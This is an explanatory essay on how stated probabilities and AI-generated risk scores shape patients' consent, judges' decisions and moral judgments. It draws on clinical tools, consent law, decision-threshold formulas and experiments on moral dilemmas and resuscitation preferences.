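# How probability information from AI systems affects moral choices and consent

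## How a probability enters a moral choice or a decision to consent

People decide whether to accept a treatment, and whether an act is justified, partly by how likely they think its outcomes are. AI systems now supply many of those likelihoods. Surgery to replace an arthritic knee, for example, helps many patients a great deal, but about one in five get no worthwhile improvement. At an orthopaedic clinic in Austin, Texas, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, gave 101 patients who were considering the operation a personal report from a machine-learning model (the "digital twin" of the title is a simulation of the individual patient). The developers had trained the model on records of more than 700,000 people who had had the same operation. It used each patient's age, weight, other illnesses, knee function and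 a few similar facts to compute the percentage chance of a noticeable improvement in the knee and that of a serious complication, such as an infected joint, a blood clot in the lung or death. Patients read the report and then met the surgeon before deciding whether to have the operation.

Someone who can hardly walk and someone whose knee only interferes with tennis may receive the same two percentages and reasonably make different choices. For that reason, the patients in Austin also answered questions about how much lasting relief they wanted and how much surgical risk they would accept. A number from an AI system can change both how likely a person thinks an outcome is and how much weight they give that likelihood. Researchers have mostly studied probabilities and AI advice separately. Few experiments combine a probability, an AI source and a moral choice, so findings about one of these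 may not apply to the others.

### The numbers and the systems that supply them

A stated probability is a likelihood given to the decision-maker as a number, such as 20%. A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is for one person or case, and it can be a number or a category such as "high risk". The complication figure in the knee report is both a stated probability and a risk score. Categories deserve some suspicion because someone chose the boundary between "medium" and "high", and that choice reflects a view about how much risk is too much.

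ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, found that 71% of the non-federal acute care hospitals that answered its survey used predictive AI within their electronic patient records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital and mathematicians from MIT developed one predictive tool, POTTER, a phone app for emergency surgery. The surgeon answers a short series of questions, each depending on the answer before it, and the app returns the patient's risk of death and of 18 complications. The hospital's *Predicting Surgical Risk Using Artificial Intelligence* lists counselling patients and families among the uses of such predictions. Altieri (2023), a surgeon who has used POTTER, finds it helpful in conversations with patients whose prognosis is poor. She points out that its developers trained it mainly on American outcomes from 2007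 to 2013, which may not match the risks later patients face.

Courts and welfare agencies use scores of the same type. Green and Chen (2021) describe in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* how judges see a defendant's estimated likelihood of reoffending when they decide on pretrial release or sentencing, and how child-welfare officials see a child's estimated risk of abuse or neglect when they decide where to intervene.

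Chatbots supply likelihoods on request, on almost any subject. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence in Orthopedic Surgery*, a review from 2026, cites a comparison with Google in which ChatGPT gave accurate and accessible answers to patients' questions about robotic hip replacement. A chatbot may also give a forecast, which is a stated probability for a future event, even one without a long run of similar past cases, such as a particular election. It may also attach a stated confidence, which is anything an AI system says or displays about how likely its own answer is to be right. A reader can easily confuse this confidence with the probability of the event itself. If a chatbot puts the risk of a complication at 5% and adds that it is 90% sure, the 5% is the patient's estimated risk and the 90% is the chatbot's stated confidence in that estimate.

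A patient may also want to know how reliable a probability is. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probability itself, and clinicians often convey it as a range, such as 10–30%. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk of a complication will have that complication. Calibration is therefore a property of many predictions taken together, which troubles some clinicians. For *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, Rosen, Bader and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 surgeons about emergency operations, and one remarked that a patient's risk "always ends up being 100% for whatever happens to you". This is true once the outcome is known, but before the operation the surgeon and patient have little to go on except what happened to similar people, and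 a well-calibrated figure summarises that fairly.

### Consent and material risk

In medicine, the law requires doctors to tell patients some of this information. Valid consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, with adequate information and understanding. For a long time, the medical profession largely decided how much information was adequate. Two court decisions, neither of them about computers, based the standard on what patients need to know.

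*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, concerned a nineteen-year-old clerk who lost the use of his legs the day after a back operation, following a fall from his hospital bed. His surgeon put the risk of paralysis from the operation at about 1% but had not told him, partly because disclosure might deter patients from surgery they needed. The court held that a doctor must disclose a material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant when deciding. This depends on both how often the harm occurs and how severe it is, so even a very small chance of death or serious disablement may be material. The court left a jury to decide whether the 1% risk should have been disclosed.

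In the UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the patient, Nadine Montgomery, was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. When diabetic mothers give birth vaginally, the baby's shoulders get stuck in 9–10% of cases. Midwives and doctors can usually free the baby, and the chance of brain damage or death from lack of oxygen is below 0.1%. The obstetrician did not mention the problem because she expected any diabetic woman who heard of it to ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with cerebral palsy. The lower courts found no duty to warn because the probability of a grave injury was tiny. The Supreme Court found for Mrs Montgomery on the basis of the 9–10% risk, since a stuck shoulder is itself an emergency, with risks to the mother, and a planned caesarean would have avoided it at very little risk.

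Nobody disputed either percentage, but the courts disagreed about which event the patient needed to hear about, a question no percentage can settle. The judges held that whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on the nature of the harm, its effect on this particular patient's life, what she hopes to gain and what the alternatives are. They added that the doctor must make the information comprehensible, and that bombarding the patient with technical detail does not fulfil this duty. A patient may also decline to hear about risks.

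An accurate risk calculator does not make consent valid by itself, but American policy encourages its use. CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, measures the share of non-emergency surgical patients whose team used a calculator to estimate their personal risks and whose surgeon then discussed those risks with them. Doctors also keep some control over which options they discuss. The legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy reports that the UK's highest court ruled in 2023, in McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board, that accepted professional practice determines which alternative treatments are reasonable and so must be discussed.

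### The decision threshold

A risk can be material without being decisive. How high a probability must be before it should change what someone does depends on what there is to gain and lose, and the relation is simple enough to write down. Let p be the probability that some bad outcome will occur if nobody acts. Let B be the benefit of acting if the outcome would have occurred, and H the harm of acting if it would not. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm:

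p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives p × (H + B) ≥ H. The decision threshold, the probability above which a person with given values should act, is therefore

p* = H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the benefit (B) to the harm (H). It is 50% when the two are equal and 10% when the benefit is nine times the harm.

Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in the 1970s, with treatment as the act and disease as the uncertain fact. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the threshold in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a diagnostic test, which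 replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worth its risks only between the two, where the result could change the decision.

Medical facts alone do not determine the benefit (B) and harm (H) of treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's own valuation in the formula as a multiplier on the harms. Suppose a treatment seriously harms 2% of those who receive it and, in people who have the disease, halves a 20% chance of disability. A patient who considers the two outcomes equally bad should accept treatment once the probability of disease passes 20%. A patient who considers the treatment's harm twice as bad should accept it only above 40%, though both have read the same evidence correctly. A surgeon interviewed by Rosen and colleagues described the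 same difference between patients facing a 90% chance of dying. One will take the 10% chance of survival, and another will say that it has been a good life.

Anyone who sets a threshold also sets, knowingly or not, the relative weight of two kinds of mistake. Rearranging the formula gives H/B = p*/(1 − p*), so a threshold of 20% treats one needless action as a quarter as bad as one failure to act. Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, examined this for four models that could alert hospital doctors to patients likely to die within a year, so that the doctors would discuss the patients' wishes about resuscitation. They set each model's risk threshold so that 10% of admissions would trigger an alert, because doctors' time was what limited these conversations. That was sensible, but it means that a patient just below the threshold gets no alert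 because doctors' time is limited. All four models ranked patients fairly well. In 79% to 86% of pairs made up of one patient who died within the year and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died. But when the researchers inferred the relative weight of the two mistakes from the hospital doctors' existing practice and ran the models on past records, only two of the four improved on usual care.

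Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician also used a threshold. She would have offered a caesarean to a woman of Mrs Montgomery's height if the baby's estimated birth weight had exceeded 4 kg. The estimate was 3.9 kg, but such estimates have a margin of error of 10% either way, so the plausible range ran from about 3.5 to 4.3 kg. The obstetrician ignored the margin because, she testified, including it would have meant operating on virtually all diabetic women. She had also estimated the weight for a date five days before the planned delivery, and she accepted that the figure for the right date would have passed 4 kg. The baby weighed 4.25 kg. Ambiguity affects a decision only when the range crosses the threshold, and a single figure then hides how close the decision is. Mrs Montgomery also had no part in setting the threshold.

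The formula has limits as an account of moral choice. It assumes that benefits and harms can be placed on a common scale, which some people reject for some choices. Someone who believes that nobody may be locked up for a crime not yet committed will not accept detention at any value of p. The formula also requires p and B to refer to the same event. If p is the probability of any arrest, including arrest for a trivial offence, B cannot be the benefit of preventing a murder. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the calculated thresholds often look implausible beside those that doctors use. One possible reason is that people often violate expected utility theory, on which the model rests. The formula is therefore a poor description of how people decide, but it is still a good way to keep the probability separate from the values.

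### Effects on belief and effects on weighting

In a hypothetical case, a judge must decide whether to detain a defendant before trial, where p is the probability that the defendant would commit a serious offence if released. The judge counts the harm of jailing someone who would not have offended as 1, and the benefit of jailing someone who would have offended as 4. The threshold for detention is therefore 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. After reading the file, the judge puts p at 18% and is inclined to release the defendant, but then receives a risk score.

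The score may raise the judge's estimate to 23%, which is above the threshold, so the defendant goes to jail. Or the judge may still think 18% is about right, but worry more about crime or less about jail after seeing the score. If the threshold falls to 15% as a result, the defendant also goes to jail. That drop requires B to rise from 4 to about 5.7, or H to fall from 1 to about 0.7.

| | Estimate (p) | Threshold (p*) | Expected benefit of detention | Expected harm of detention | Decision |
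|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score | 18% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.82 | Release |
| Estimate rises | 23% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.77 | Detain |
| Threshold falls (B = 5.7) | 18% | 15% | 1.02 | 0.82 | Detain |

The move from 18% to 23% is an effect on belief, a change in how likely the person thinks an outcome is. The fall in the threshold is an effect on weighting, a change in how much that likelihood counts against other considerations. Green and Chen tested for both effects with 2,140 lay participants. They note that officials who defend risk scores assume the scores change only the estimates. If the scores also change the weighting, they argue, public policy has shifted without democratic deliberation. A judge's decisions alone don't show which effect occurred, so researchers need to ask for the judge's estimates too and compare decisions made at the same estimate.

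The reversal depended on the judge's initial estimate being close to 20%. A score that raises the estimate from 45% to 85% would still leave the defendant in jail, and one that raises it tenfold, from 1% to 10%, would still leave the defendant free. One surgeon, recalling an operation already known to be dangerous, asked Rosen and colleagues, "if the risk calculator spit out 30%, what am I gonna do different?" So a study that finds no change in people's choices has not shown that they ignored the number. They may have fully believed it but been too far from their thresholds for it to change their decisions.

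Near the threshold, by the judge's estimate, detention is only 0.10 units worse than release at 18% and only 0.15 units better at 23%. A small change in the probability therefore reverses a decision most easily when the decision-maker sees the least difference between the options. The defendant, who bears the whole detention, will probably see it differently. A patient who consents to surgery, by contrast, applies their own threshold.

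The reversal may be an improvement. If defendants like this one do go on to offend about 23% of the time, the score has corrected a mistake, and the judge now acts more successfully on the same values. Good information should change some choices, so a changed choice is not in itself evidence of distortion. The two consent cases rest on the same principle. Both doctors kept silent at least partly because they expected that knowing the risk would change patients' minds. The D.C. Circuit rejected that reason as paternalistic, and the UK Supreme Court treated the obstetrician's expectation as further support for a duty to tell.

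Totals can also be misleading. In the knee trial, patients who received the full report had the operation at about the same rate as the 100 patients who received only educational material, but 91% of them got the treatment they had said they wanted, compared with 76% of the others. The report may have changed who chose surgery without changing how many did. It is unclear how much the report's percentages contributed, because the questions about preferences came in the same package.

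Any distortion must lie in a person's estimate of how likely an outcome is or in the weight they give it. An estimate that moves away from the evidence is an error. A change in weight is harder to judge because it can be an improvement. A patient who sees a figure for a complication and thinks seriously for the first time about living with it may have good reason to give it more weight. But the surgeons in Rosen and colleagues' interviews also described using calculators as leverage once they had settled on a treatment, and one said that they were useful for anyone who wanted to "stack the deck against surgery". The percentage in such a conversation may be accurate, and the patient may even choose well. Judging whether the patient learned from the figure or was only pressured with it would require knowing what the patient believed and cared about before hearing it.

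## Stated probabilities in moral dilemmas

Psychologists can try to separate people's beliefs from their values by stating the probabilities in the question. They often do this with a sacrificial dilemma, a story in which someone can save several people only by killing another. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Each act kills one person and saves five, but most people approve of turning the switch and disapprove of pushing the man.

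Researchers long treated such answers as a guide to people's moral principles. Consequentialism judges acts only by their results, so a consequentialist should push the man. Deontological theories hold that duties and rights, such as the right not to be killed, limit what anyone may do to achieve good results, so a deontologist can refuse. This interpretation works only if everyone believes the push would save the five, which is why the stories present their outcomes as certain. Someone who doubts that a man's body would stop a trolley could refuse to push him for purely consequentialist reasons.

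### Doubts about outcomes that "will" happen

Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, asked people how likely they thought the outcomes of two moral dilemmas were. In one, the participant is driving a truck and must either hit a bystander or knock a car with five passengers off a cliff. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent man off a cliff. In the second experiment, with 401 people, the descriptions stated exactly who would and would not die, but participants' average probability estimates were still well below 100% for all four outcomes. The percentages in this table come from the researchers' regression, and the expected numbers of survivors are calculated from those percentages.

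| | Truck | Hostages |
|---|---|---|
| The five survive if the participant kills | 74% | 40% |
| The one dies if the participant kills | 80% | 86% |
| The five die if the participant does not kill | 74% | 68% |
| The one survives if the participant does not kill | 62% | 40% |
| Expected survivors if the participant kills | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Expected survivors if the participant does not kill | 1.9 | 2.0 |

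By these averages, killing adds two survivors in the truck story and almost none in the hostage story. Among people given only the two options, 73% thought killing was morally better in the truck story and 41% in the hostage story. Some people may have refused to push the man because they doubted that the gangster would keep his word.

People might also choose first and then adjust their probabilities to suit the choice. To test this, Shou and Song asked some participants to estimate the probabilities before choosing. They gave others a third option in which nobody died. Nearly everyone offered this option took it, so they had no killing or refusal to justify. The estimates were similar in all conditions. The researchers also report that almost everyone, including those who refused to kill, assigned killing the higher expected value. But their printed formula subtracts the chance that the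 five survive if the participant does not kill. That chance should be added when counting survivors, so the formula exaggerates the advantage of killing.

Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, provide better evidence that beliefs are only part of the explanation. They first gave 84 people 18 common dilemmas, and only 14% of the answers gave killing a 100% chance of saving the five. They then gave eight dilemmas to another 272 people. About half read that the outcomes "will" happen, and the others read that each outcome had a "100% chance" of happening. Reading "100% chance" made people more willing to kill. Support for pushing the man off the footbridge rose from 36% to 43%, and support for killing rose by 4 to 14 percentage points in six other dilemmas. Most people still refused to push the man, even when told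 that pushing him had a 100% chance of working.

The simplest explanation is that people took "will" as a prediction that might fail, much as patients can take a doctor's "unlikely" to mean many different things. But a number may also encourage people to calculate, which would give the five lives more weight without changing anyone's beliefs. Shou and colleagues did not ask these 272 people how likely they thought the outcomes were, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

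A story can also imply a probability without stating it. In *The Effect of Probability Anchors on Moral Decision Making*, Brand and Oaksford gave participants an anchor, a reference figure from which they could work out the chance of success. In one dilemma, poisonous fumes are spreading towards five hospital patients, and an attendant can divert the fumes into a room with one patient. Participants read that after ten minutes there is a 50% chance that a lethal level has reached the five, and that five, ten or fifteen minutes had passed. Across the dilemmas, 225 people's ratings of how permissible the act was depended on the implied probability, even for acts that people usually reject on principle.

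The trolley story was an exception, perhaps because it implied the chance of success through the length of an old, frayed signal wire and participants didn't believe that the length mattered. When Brand and Oaksford stated the probabilities outright to another 70 people, the trolley ratings changed too. In the transplant dilemma, where a doctor can kill a healthy person to supply organs to five patients, probability made little difference in either experiment. Most people already considered the act forbidden, so a lower chance of success could hardly make it seem worse.

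### Equal increases in risk

People who accept a stated probability may still weigh the same change in risk differently depending on the starting risk. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, tested this with 1,019 people, each of whom read one of eight short stories. In four of them, a man named Harry can save two people from certain death, but his plan raises the risk of death for a group of four bystanders by 25 percentage points, from a starting risk of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. In the other four, Harry can lower the risk to a group of eight by 25 points, but only by killing one bystander. Participants rated whether he should carry out the plan, from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should).

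All eight plans have the same expected value. If the bystanders' risk starts at r, the expected number of additional deaths is

4 × (r + 0.25) − 4 × r = 1

and the starting risk cancels out. Harry therefore saves two people at the cost of one expected death. In the stories about the group of eight, he saves 8 × 0.25 = 2 expected lives at the cost of one certain death. The average ratings nevertheless differed:

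| Range of the 25-point change | Raising the risk to four bystanders to save two people | Lowering the risk to eight people by killing one |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0% and 25% | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| Between 25% and 50% | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| Between 50% and 75% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Between 75% and 100% | −0.55 | 0.81 |

Support for endangering the bystanders fell as their risk of death approached 100%, and on average people opposed the plan that was certain to kill them. The small differences in the right-hand column were not statistically significant.

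The largest drop comes at the last step, so people may simply object to causing certain death. Ryazanov and colleagues report that the trend persisted without the 75–100% story, but they give the same statistics for that test as for all four stories, apparently because of a misprint. A later experiment in the same paper is better evidence because none of its risks reached 100%. Raising the risk to ten bystanders from 5% to 50% to save five people received an average rating of 0.71, while raising it from 50% to 95% received −0.56. When the same percentages applied to the loss of a $10,000 investment, the ratings were 0.12 and 0.05, a negligible difference. If people had a general difficulty with percentages, it should have affected their ratings of the money stories too.

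Another experiment, with 329 people, varied both the size of the increase in risk and the final risk. Plans that left the bystanders at a 50% risk received an average rating of 1.27, and plans that left them at 100% averaged −1.18. Ratings did not differ significantly between increases of 25 and 50 points, even among the 71% of participants who correctly recalled both percentages. These participants seem to have given nearly all the weight to the final percentage. They may have given the size of the increase some weight, since plans with the smaller increase received slightly higher ratings in both comparisons, and a larger sample might have confirmed that difference.

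The pattern was stronger when participants had to choose between two plans. On average, they preferred raising one group's risk of death from 0% to 85% over raising another group's from 85% to 100%. With four people in each group, the first plan adds 3.4 expected deaths and the second adds 0.6. They had no clear preference between an increase from 0% to 95% and one from 95% to 100%, although the first adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second adds 0.2. When people judged those last two plans separately, they approved of the second and opposed the first.

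### Whether a moral theory can justify the pattern

A consequentialist who counts expected lives cannot justify the pattern, because each 25-point increase adds exactly one expected death. If people have a right not to have their risk of death raised, but no right to have it lowered, that could explain why the starting point mattered for harms and not for benefits, but not why a rise from 75% should violate the right more than a rise from 0%. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that the right against having one's risk raised to 100% may be stronger than the right against having it raised to 50%. They leave the defence of that idea to later work, and without one the proposal mostly restates the finding.

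Under contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whether an act is permissible depends on whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the principle behind it. One version compares people's complaints before anyone knows who will die. Each bystander can complain that their chance of survival falls by 25 percentage points, while each of the two people in danger would lose any chance of survival if Harry did nothing. That comparison is the same in all four stories. Another version considers the complaints of those who die. A bystander who dies has lost their life, whatever the risk was beforehand, and the complaint against Harry seems weaker if the bystander would probably have died anyway. This version also fails to support the pattern.

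The philosopher John Oberdiek defends a right against being put at risk, based on people's control over their own lives. This concern for autonomy may make it worse to raise someone's risk from 0% to 25% than to raise the risk of someone already at 75%, because only the first person was safe to begin with.

Two other considerations fit the ratings better. Many people think that those who are worst off have the strongest claim to protection, and bystanders who already face a 75% risk have much worse prospects than those who face none. The same 25-point increase also removes a larger share of a person's remaining chance of survival when the starting risk is higher: a quarter at 0%, a third at 25%, half at 50% and all of it at 75%. Someone could reasonably object more to taking away a person's last chance of survival than to reducing a good one.

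Neither consideration is strong enough to support the direct comparisons. To be indifferent between a change between 0 and 95% and a change between 95 and 100%, a person must count each of the last five percentage points 19 times as heavily as each of the first 95. It is hard to think of a reason to do this, and people who judged the same plans separately did not. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that designers who want autonomous vehicles to match public moral judgment would have to account for the final probability of harm. In the 85% comparison, a vehicle that followed the average preference would cause 2.8 more expected deaths than necessary.

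### Ratios and decision thresholds

People may also accept a rule against killing and think that enough benefit can override it. Philosophers call this view threshold deontology. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, tested how people decide what is enough. They calculated an expected ratio:

(number saved × probability of saving them) / (number killed × probability of killing them)

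In small experiments, the ratio of lives saved to lives lost mattered more than the net number of lives saved. Killing 100 people to save 200 got no more support than killing one to save two. The researchers then gave 616 people a scenario in which a man can destroy a missile heading for a house, but the explosion may kill people in a field below. Average support was 1.41 when the expected ratio was 1.25, and 2.97 when it was 5. At a given ratio, the probability of harm made no detectable difference. A 1% chance of killing 100 people to save five was rated 3.17, and the certain killing of one person to save five was rated 2.81.

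Uncertainty about the benefit did reduce support. Another 603 people read versions in which Bob would certainly kill someone, but the missile might miss the house anyway. With the expected ratio held constant, average support was 2.62 when the missile was certain to hit and −0.41 when the chance of a hit was 1%. People may reasonably hesitate to kill someone to prevent a disaster that is very unlikely to happen, even if it would kill hundreds.

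Suppose a person will kill only if the expected ratio is at least T. If the act certainly kills one person and saves five with probability p, the ratio is 5p, so the person should act when

p ≥ T / 5

The decision threshold is 20% for a consequentialist, who requires one expected life saved for each life taken (T = 1), and 60% for someone who requires three (T = 3). If T is above 5, no probability is high enough. A moral rule can therefore be represented as a higher decision threshold. The missile experiments suggest that this formula is too simple, because people require a higher ratio of expected lives saved to lives taken when the benefit is uncertain.

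Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that their results fit threshold deontology, but most participants' choices in the first missile experiment also fit consequentialism. At a ratio of 1.25, 72% would have fired the rocket, and at a ratio of 5, 88% would have. A consequentialist would have fired at both ratios. The 16-point rise is good evidence that some people have a threshold between those values, but it provides little evidence about the others.

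The 2023 results also seem to conflict with those from 2021, when a high final probability of harm greatly reduced support. The design may explain the difference. In the missile stories, everyone in the field starts out safe, and the number of people at risk falls as the probability rises. Participants' aversion to near-certain death could have cancelled out their aversion to endangering many people.

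Both papers measured how confident people were that someone "should" act. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo points out that a middling answer is hard to interpret, because it could come from someone who is unsure or from someone who is sure that either choice is permissible. Yeo therefore asked whether one option was morally required or both were permissible. In one story, a captain can take a 90% chance of rescuing 50 people or rescue 45 for certain. In another version, the chance is 10% and the certain option saves five. Within each version, both options have the same expected number of survivors.

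Philosophers have given reasons for every answer. The captain may have a duty to avoid the worst outcome, which favours the certain rescue. Solidarity may require giving all 50 a chance, at least if the chance is substantial. If every life adds the same value, the captain is permitted to choose either. Participants were also divided. The least common view, both in this story and in one about toxic gas, was that the certain option is required. Yeo found no sign that the answers depended on whether the probability was 10% or 90%. However, about half of the 400 people failed an attention check, which left only about 50 for each version, so the study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. Still, the results are a reason not to treat any one attitude to risk as the moral norm from which other people deviate.

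### A single figure or a range

An honest estimate is often ambiguous, and experiments with money have repeatedly found that people avoid ambiguous options when they stand to gain. Song, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *Moral judgments under uncertainty*, expected the same in moral dilemmas. Their 549 participants ranked three options: doing nothing, so that five people would die; killing one person and leaving the five with a precise risk of dying, such as 20%; or killing one person and leaving the five with a risk somewhere in a range, such as 10–30%. Someone who takes the middle of the range as the best estimate has no reason to prefer one of the last two options over the other. Some participants read about the chance of survival and others about the equivalent chance of death.

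People showed no significant aversion to the range when the descriptions referred to survival, and they preferred it to the precise figure when the descriptions referred to death. A second experiment, with 355 people, raised the risk that the five would die even after the killing to 80%, or to a range around 80%. The odds that a typical participant would rank the range above the precise figure were about ten to one when the descriptions referred to death and about even when they referred to survival. Perhaps a range of 60–100% lets people hope for 60%, whereas 80% sounds final. Song and colleagues did not test that explanation. Participants also could not rank options as equal, so even a slight preference would have decided the order.

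In the second experiment, most participants ranked killing one person and leaving five with an 80% risk of death above doing nothing, even though both options result in five expected deaths (1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5). This was surprising because psychologists more often find that people prefer harm from inaction to equal harm from action. All the dilemmas in both experiments involved indirect killing, such as turning a switch, and the preference for acting might disappear if people had to push someone.

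Adding an honest range to a reported probability can change a person's choice even when the best estimate stays the same. The direction of the change is hard to predict from experiments with money.

### Risk as an excuse

People who respond to these hypothetical dilemmas don't gain or lose money by their answers. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016), 100 students made choices about real money for themselves or for the American Red Cross, and one randomly selected choice per student was carried out. Exley first found how much money for the charity each student valued as highly as $10 for themselves. She then used these amounts as prizes in lotteries with stated chances of paying nothing, and measured how much each risk lowered the value students placed on a lottery.

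A 5% risk of paying nothing lowered the value students placed on a lottery for the charity by 8% when the alternative was a certain payment to the charity, and by 32% when the alternative was a certain payment to themselves. When their interests conflicted with the charity's, a 50% risk lowered the value of a lottery for the charity by 60% and that of a lottery for themselves by only 40%. Without a conflict, the reduction was about 50% for both.

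This is the clearest evidence so far of an effect on weighting. Students had the same information about the 5% risk in both comparisons, and only their own stake changed. A general dislike of risky donations cannot explain the result, because it would also have appeared when the students had nothing to gain. Exley concludes that they used the risk as an excuse not to give. Students who did this were also more likely, in a separate task, to avoid finding out whether their choices were selfish, which supports her conclusion. The pattern recurred when the money went to another participant instead of a charity.

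In a later experiment on charitable giving, Villeval and co-authors found that people also used ambiguity as an excuse, about as much as they used known risks. The excuse was stronger when the cost of the donation was ambiguous than when its benefit was.

An accurate probability can therefore give people an excuse to do what they already wanted to do. The surgeons who described using risk calculators to push for a treatment they had already chosen may have been doing something similar, though with a patient's decision at stake instead of their own money. Checking the figure's accuracy would not reveal the excuse. An observer would have to check whether the same person gives a 5% risk as much weight when it counts against their own interests.

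### From stories to real decisions

Hypothetical cases allow comparisons that would be impossible or unethical in practice. No hospital could raise patients' risk of death by the same amount from four different starting points, and records of real decisions rarely separate a probability from the severity of the illness behind it. With invented stories, researchers can hold everything else constant and test whether a stated probability changes people's judgments. People can also use the stories to test moral principles, by comparing their answers to two cases and considering whether they want to defend the difference.

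The size of an effect in a hypothetical dilemma is a poor guide to its size in a clinic or a court. Shou and Song found that participants bring their own beliefs to the dilemma. Participants also judge within minutes what a stranger should do to other strangers. A patient who consents to surgery accepts a risk to their own body, usually for their own benefit, and can ask questions or wait. A judge has professional duties and may have to explain the decision. People's answers to a dilemma may also differ from what they would do, since approving of a killing on a scale from −5 to 5 has no real consequences. Exley's experiment avoids this last problem by using real money, but the sums were small and the participants were students at one university.

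In real decisions, people may also judge a probability by its source. In these experiments, the number came from the researcher who wrote the story or ran the lottery, and participants had no track record or competing estimate to check it against. None of the experiments attributed the number to an AI system. People might trust a 20% estimate more or less if it came from an AI system than if it came from a doctor, and they might also feel less responsible for acting on the AI system's estimate. Experiments on moral advice from AI systems address some of these questions, but the advice is usually a recommendation, not a probability. A direct test would give people the same dilemma and the same 20% figure, vary only whether the figure came from a person or an AI system, and ask for both their choice and their own estimate of the risk.

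## Risk numbers and patients' consent to treatment

Patients, unlike most participants in experiments on moral dilemmas, decide about their own bodies. Hospitals often ask patients to decide in advance whether staff should attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the patient's heart stops. CPR involves chest compressions and often a breathing tube and a ventilator. Most hospital patients who receive it die anyway, and some survivors have brain damage. A patient who does not want CPR can have a do-not-resuscitate order.

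Studies of risk information measure four things: understanding (whether patients can report the facts correctly), perceived risk (how likely an outcome seems to them), stated intention (what they say they would choose), and actual consent (what they accept or refuse). A change in one need not change the others.

### Answers before and after hearing the odds

*The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* (Murphy et al., 1994) surveyed 287 patients, with an average age of 77, at a geriatric practice in Denver. At first, 41% said they would want CPR if their heart stopped during an acute illness. This fell to 22% after they learned that the chance of surviving to leave hospital was 10–17%. If they had a chronic illness that left them less than a year to live, 11% wanted CPR at first, and 5% did after learning that the chance of survival was 0–5%.

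A patient's decision threshold for CPR is the lowest chance of survival that would make it worth the risk of a failed attempt, which could mean dying on a ventilator instead of peacefully. The 22% who still wanted CPR presumably had low thresholds or didn't believe the figures applied to them. Among patients aged 86 or over, only 6% still wanted CPR in an acute illness. They may have expected less benefit from surviving, or thought their own chances of survival were worse than 10–17%.

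Because Murphy and colleagues compared two answers from the same people, differences between patients cannot explain the change. But they had no control group that answered twice without hearing the odds in between. Some people may have changed their answer because the repeated question suggested that the first one was wrong, or because they had thought about CPR for several minutes. The fall from 41% to 22% is a net figure, so more than 19% of the patients may have changed their minds, some of them in favour of CPR. All the patients were saying what they would want in an imagined emergency.

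The patients heard risks as ranges. A range of 10–17% might express uncertainty about a single probability, or it might describe the spread between healthier and sicker patients. In the second case, a patient should ask which end of the range applies to them. They need the answer if their decision would change at a risk of 12%, but not if it would change at 5% or 30%. Nobody in the study heard a single figure, so it is unclear whether one such as 13% would have changed more or fewer minds.

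The simplest explanation for the change is that patients had expected much better odds. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, a survey of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 or over, supports this. Only 9.3% knew that a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside a hospital has at most a 25% chance of surviving to leave hospital. After adjustment for social differences and health, these people were 18 percentage points more likely than the others not to want CPR. This is only a correlation, and people who had already decided against CPR may have had more reason to learn about it. Hearing a clinician state the odds may also have led some of the Denver patients to give poor odds more weight without changing their estimates.

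### Trials with a control group

*Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* (Becker, Lecheler and colleagues, 2019) combined 11 randomised trials with 1,463 patients. Among patients who received extra information about resuscitation or help in planning their care, 38.6% wanted CPR, compared with 53.6% of the control groups. In the eight trials that used a video, patients who received the extra information were 44% less likely to want CPR than the control groups, but there was no detectable difference in the three trials without a video.

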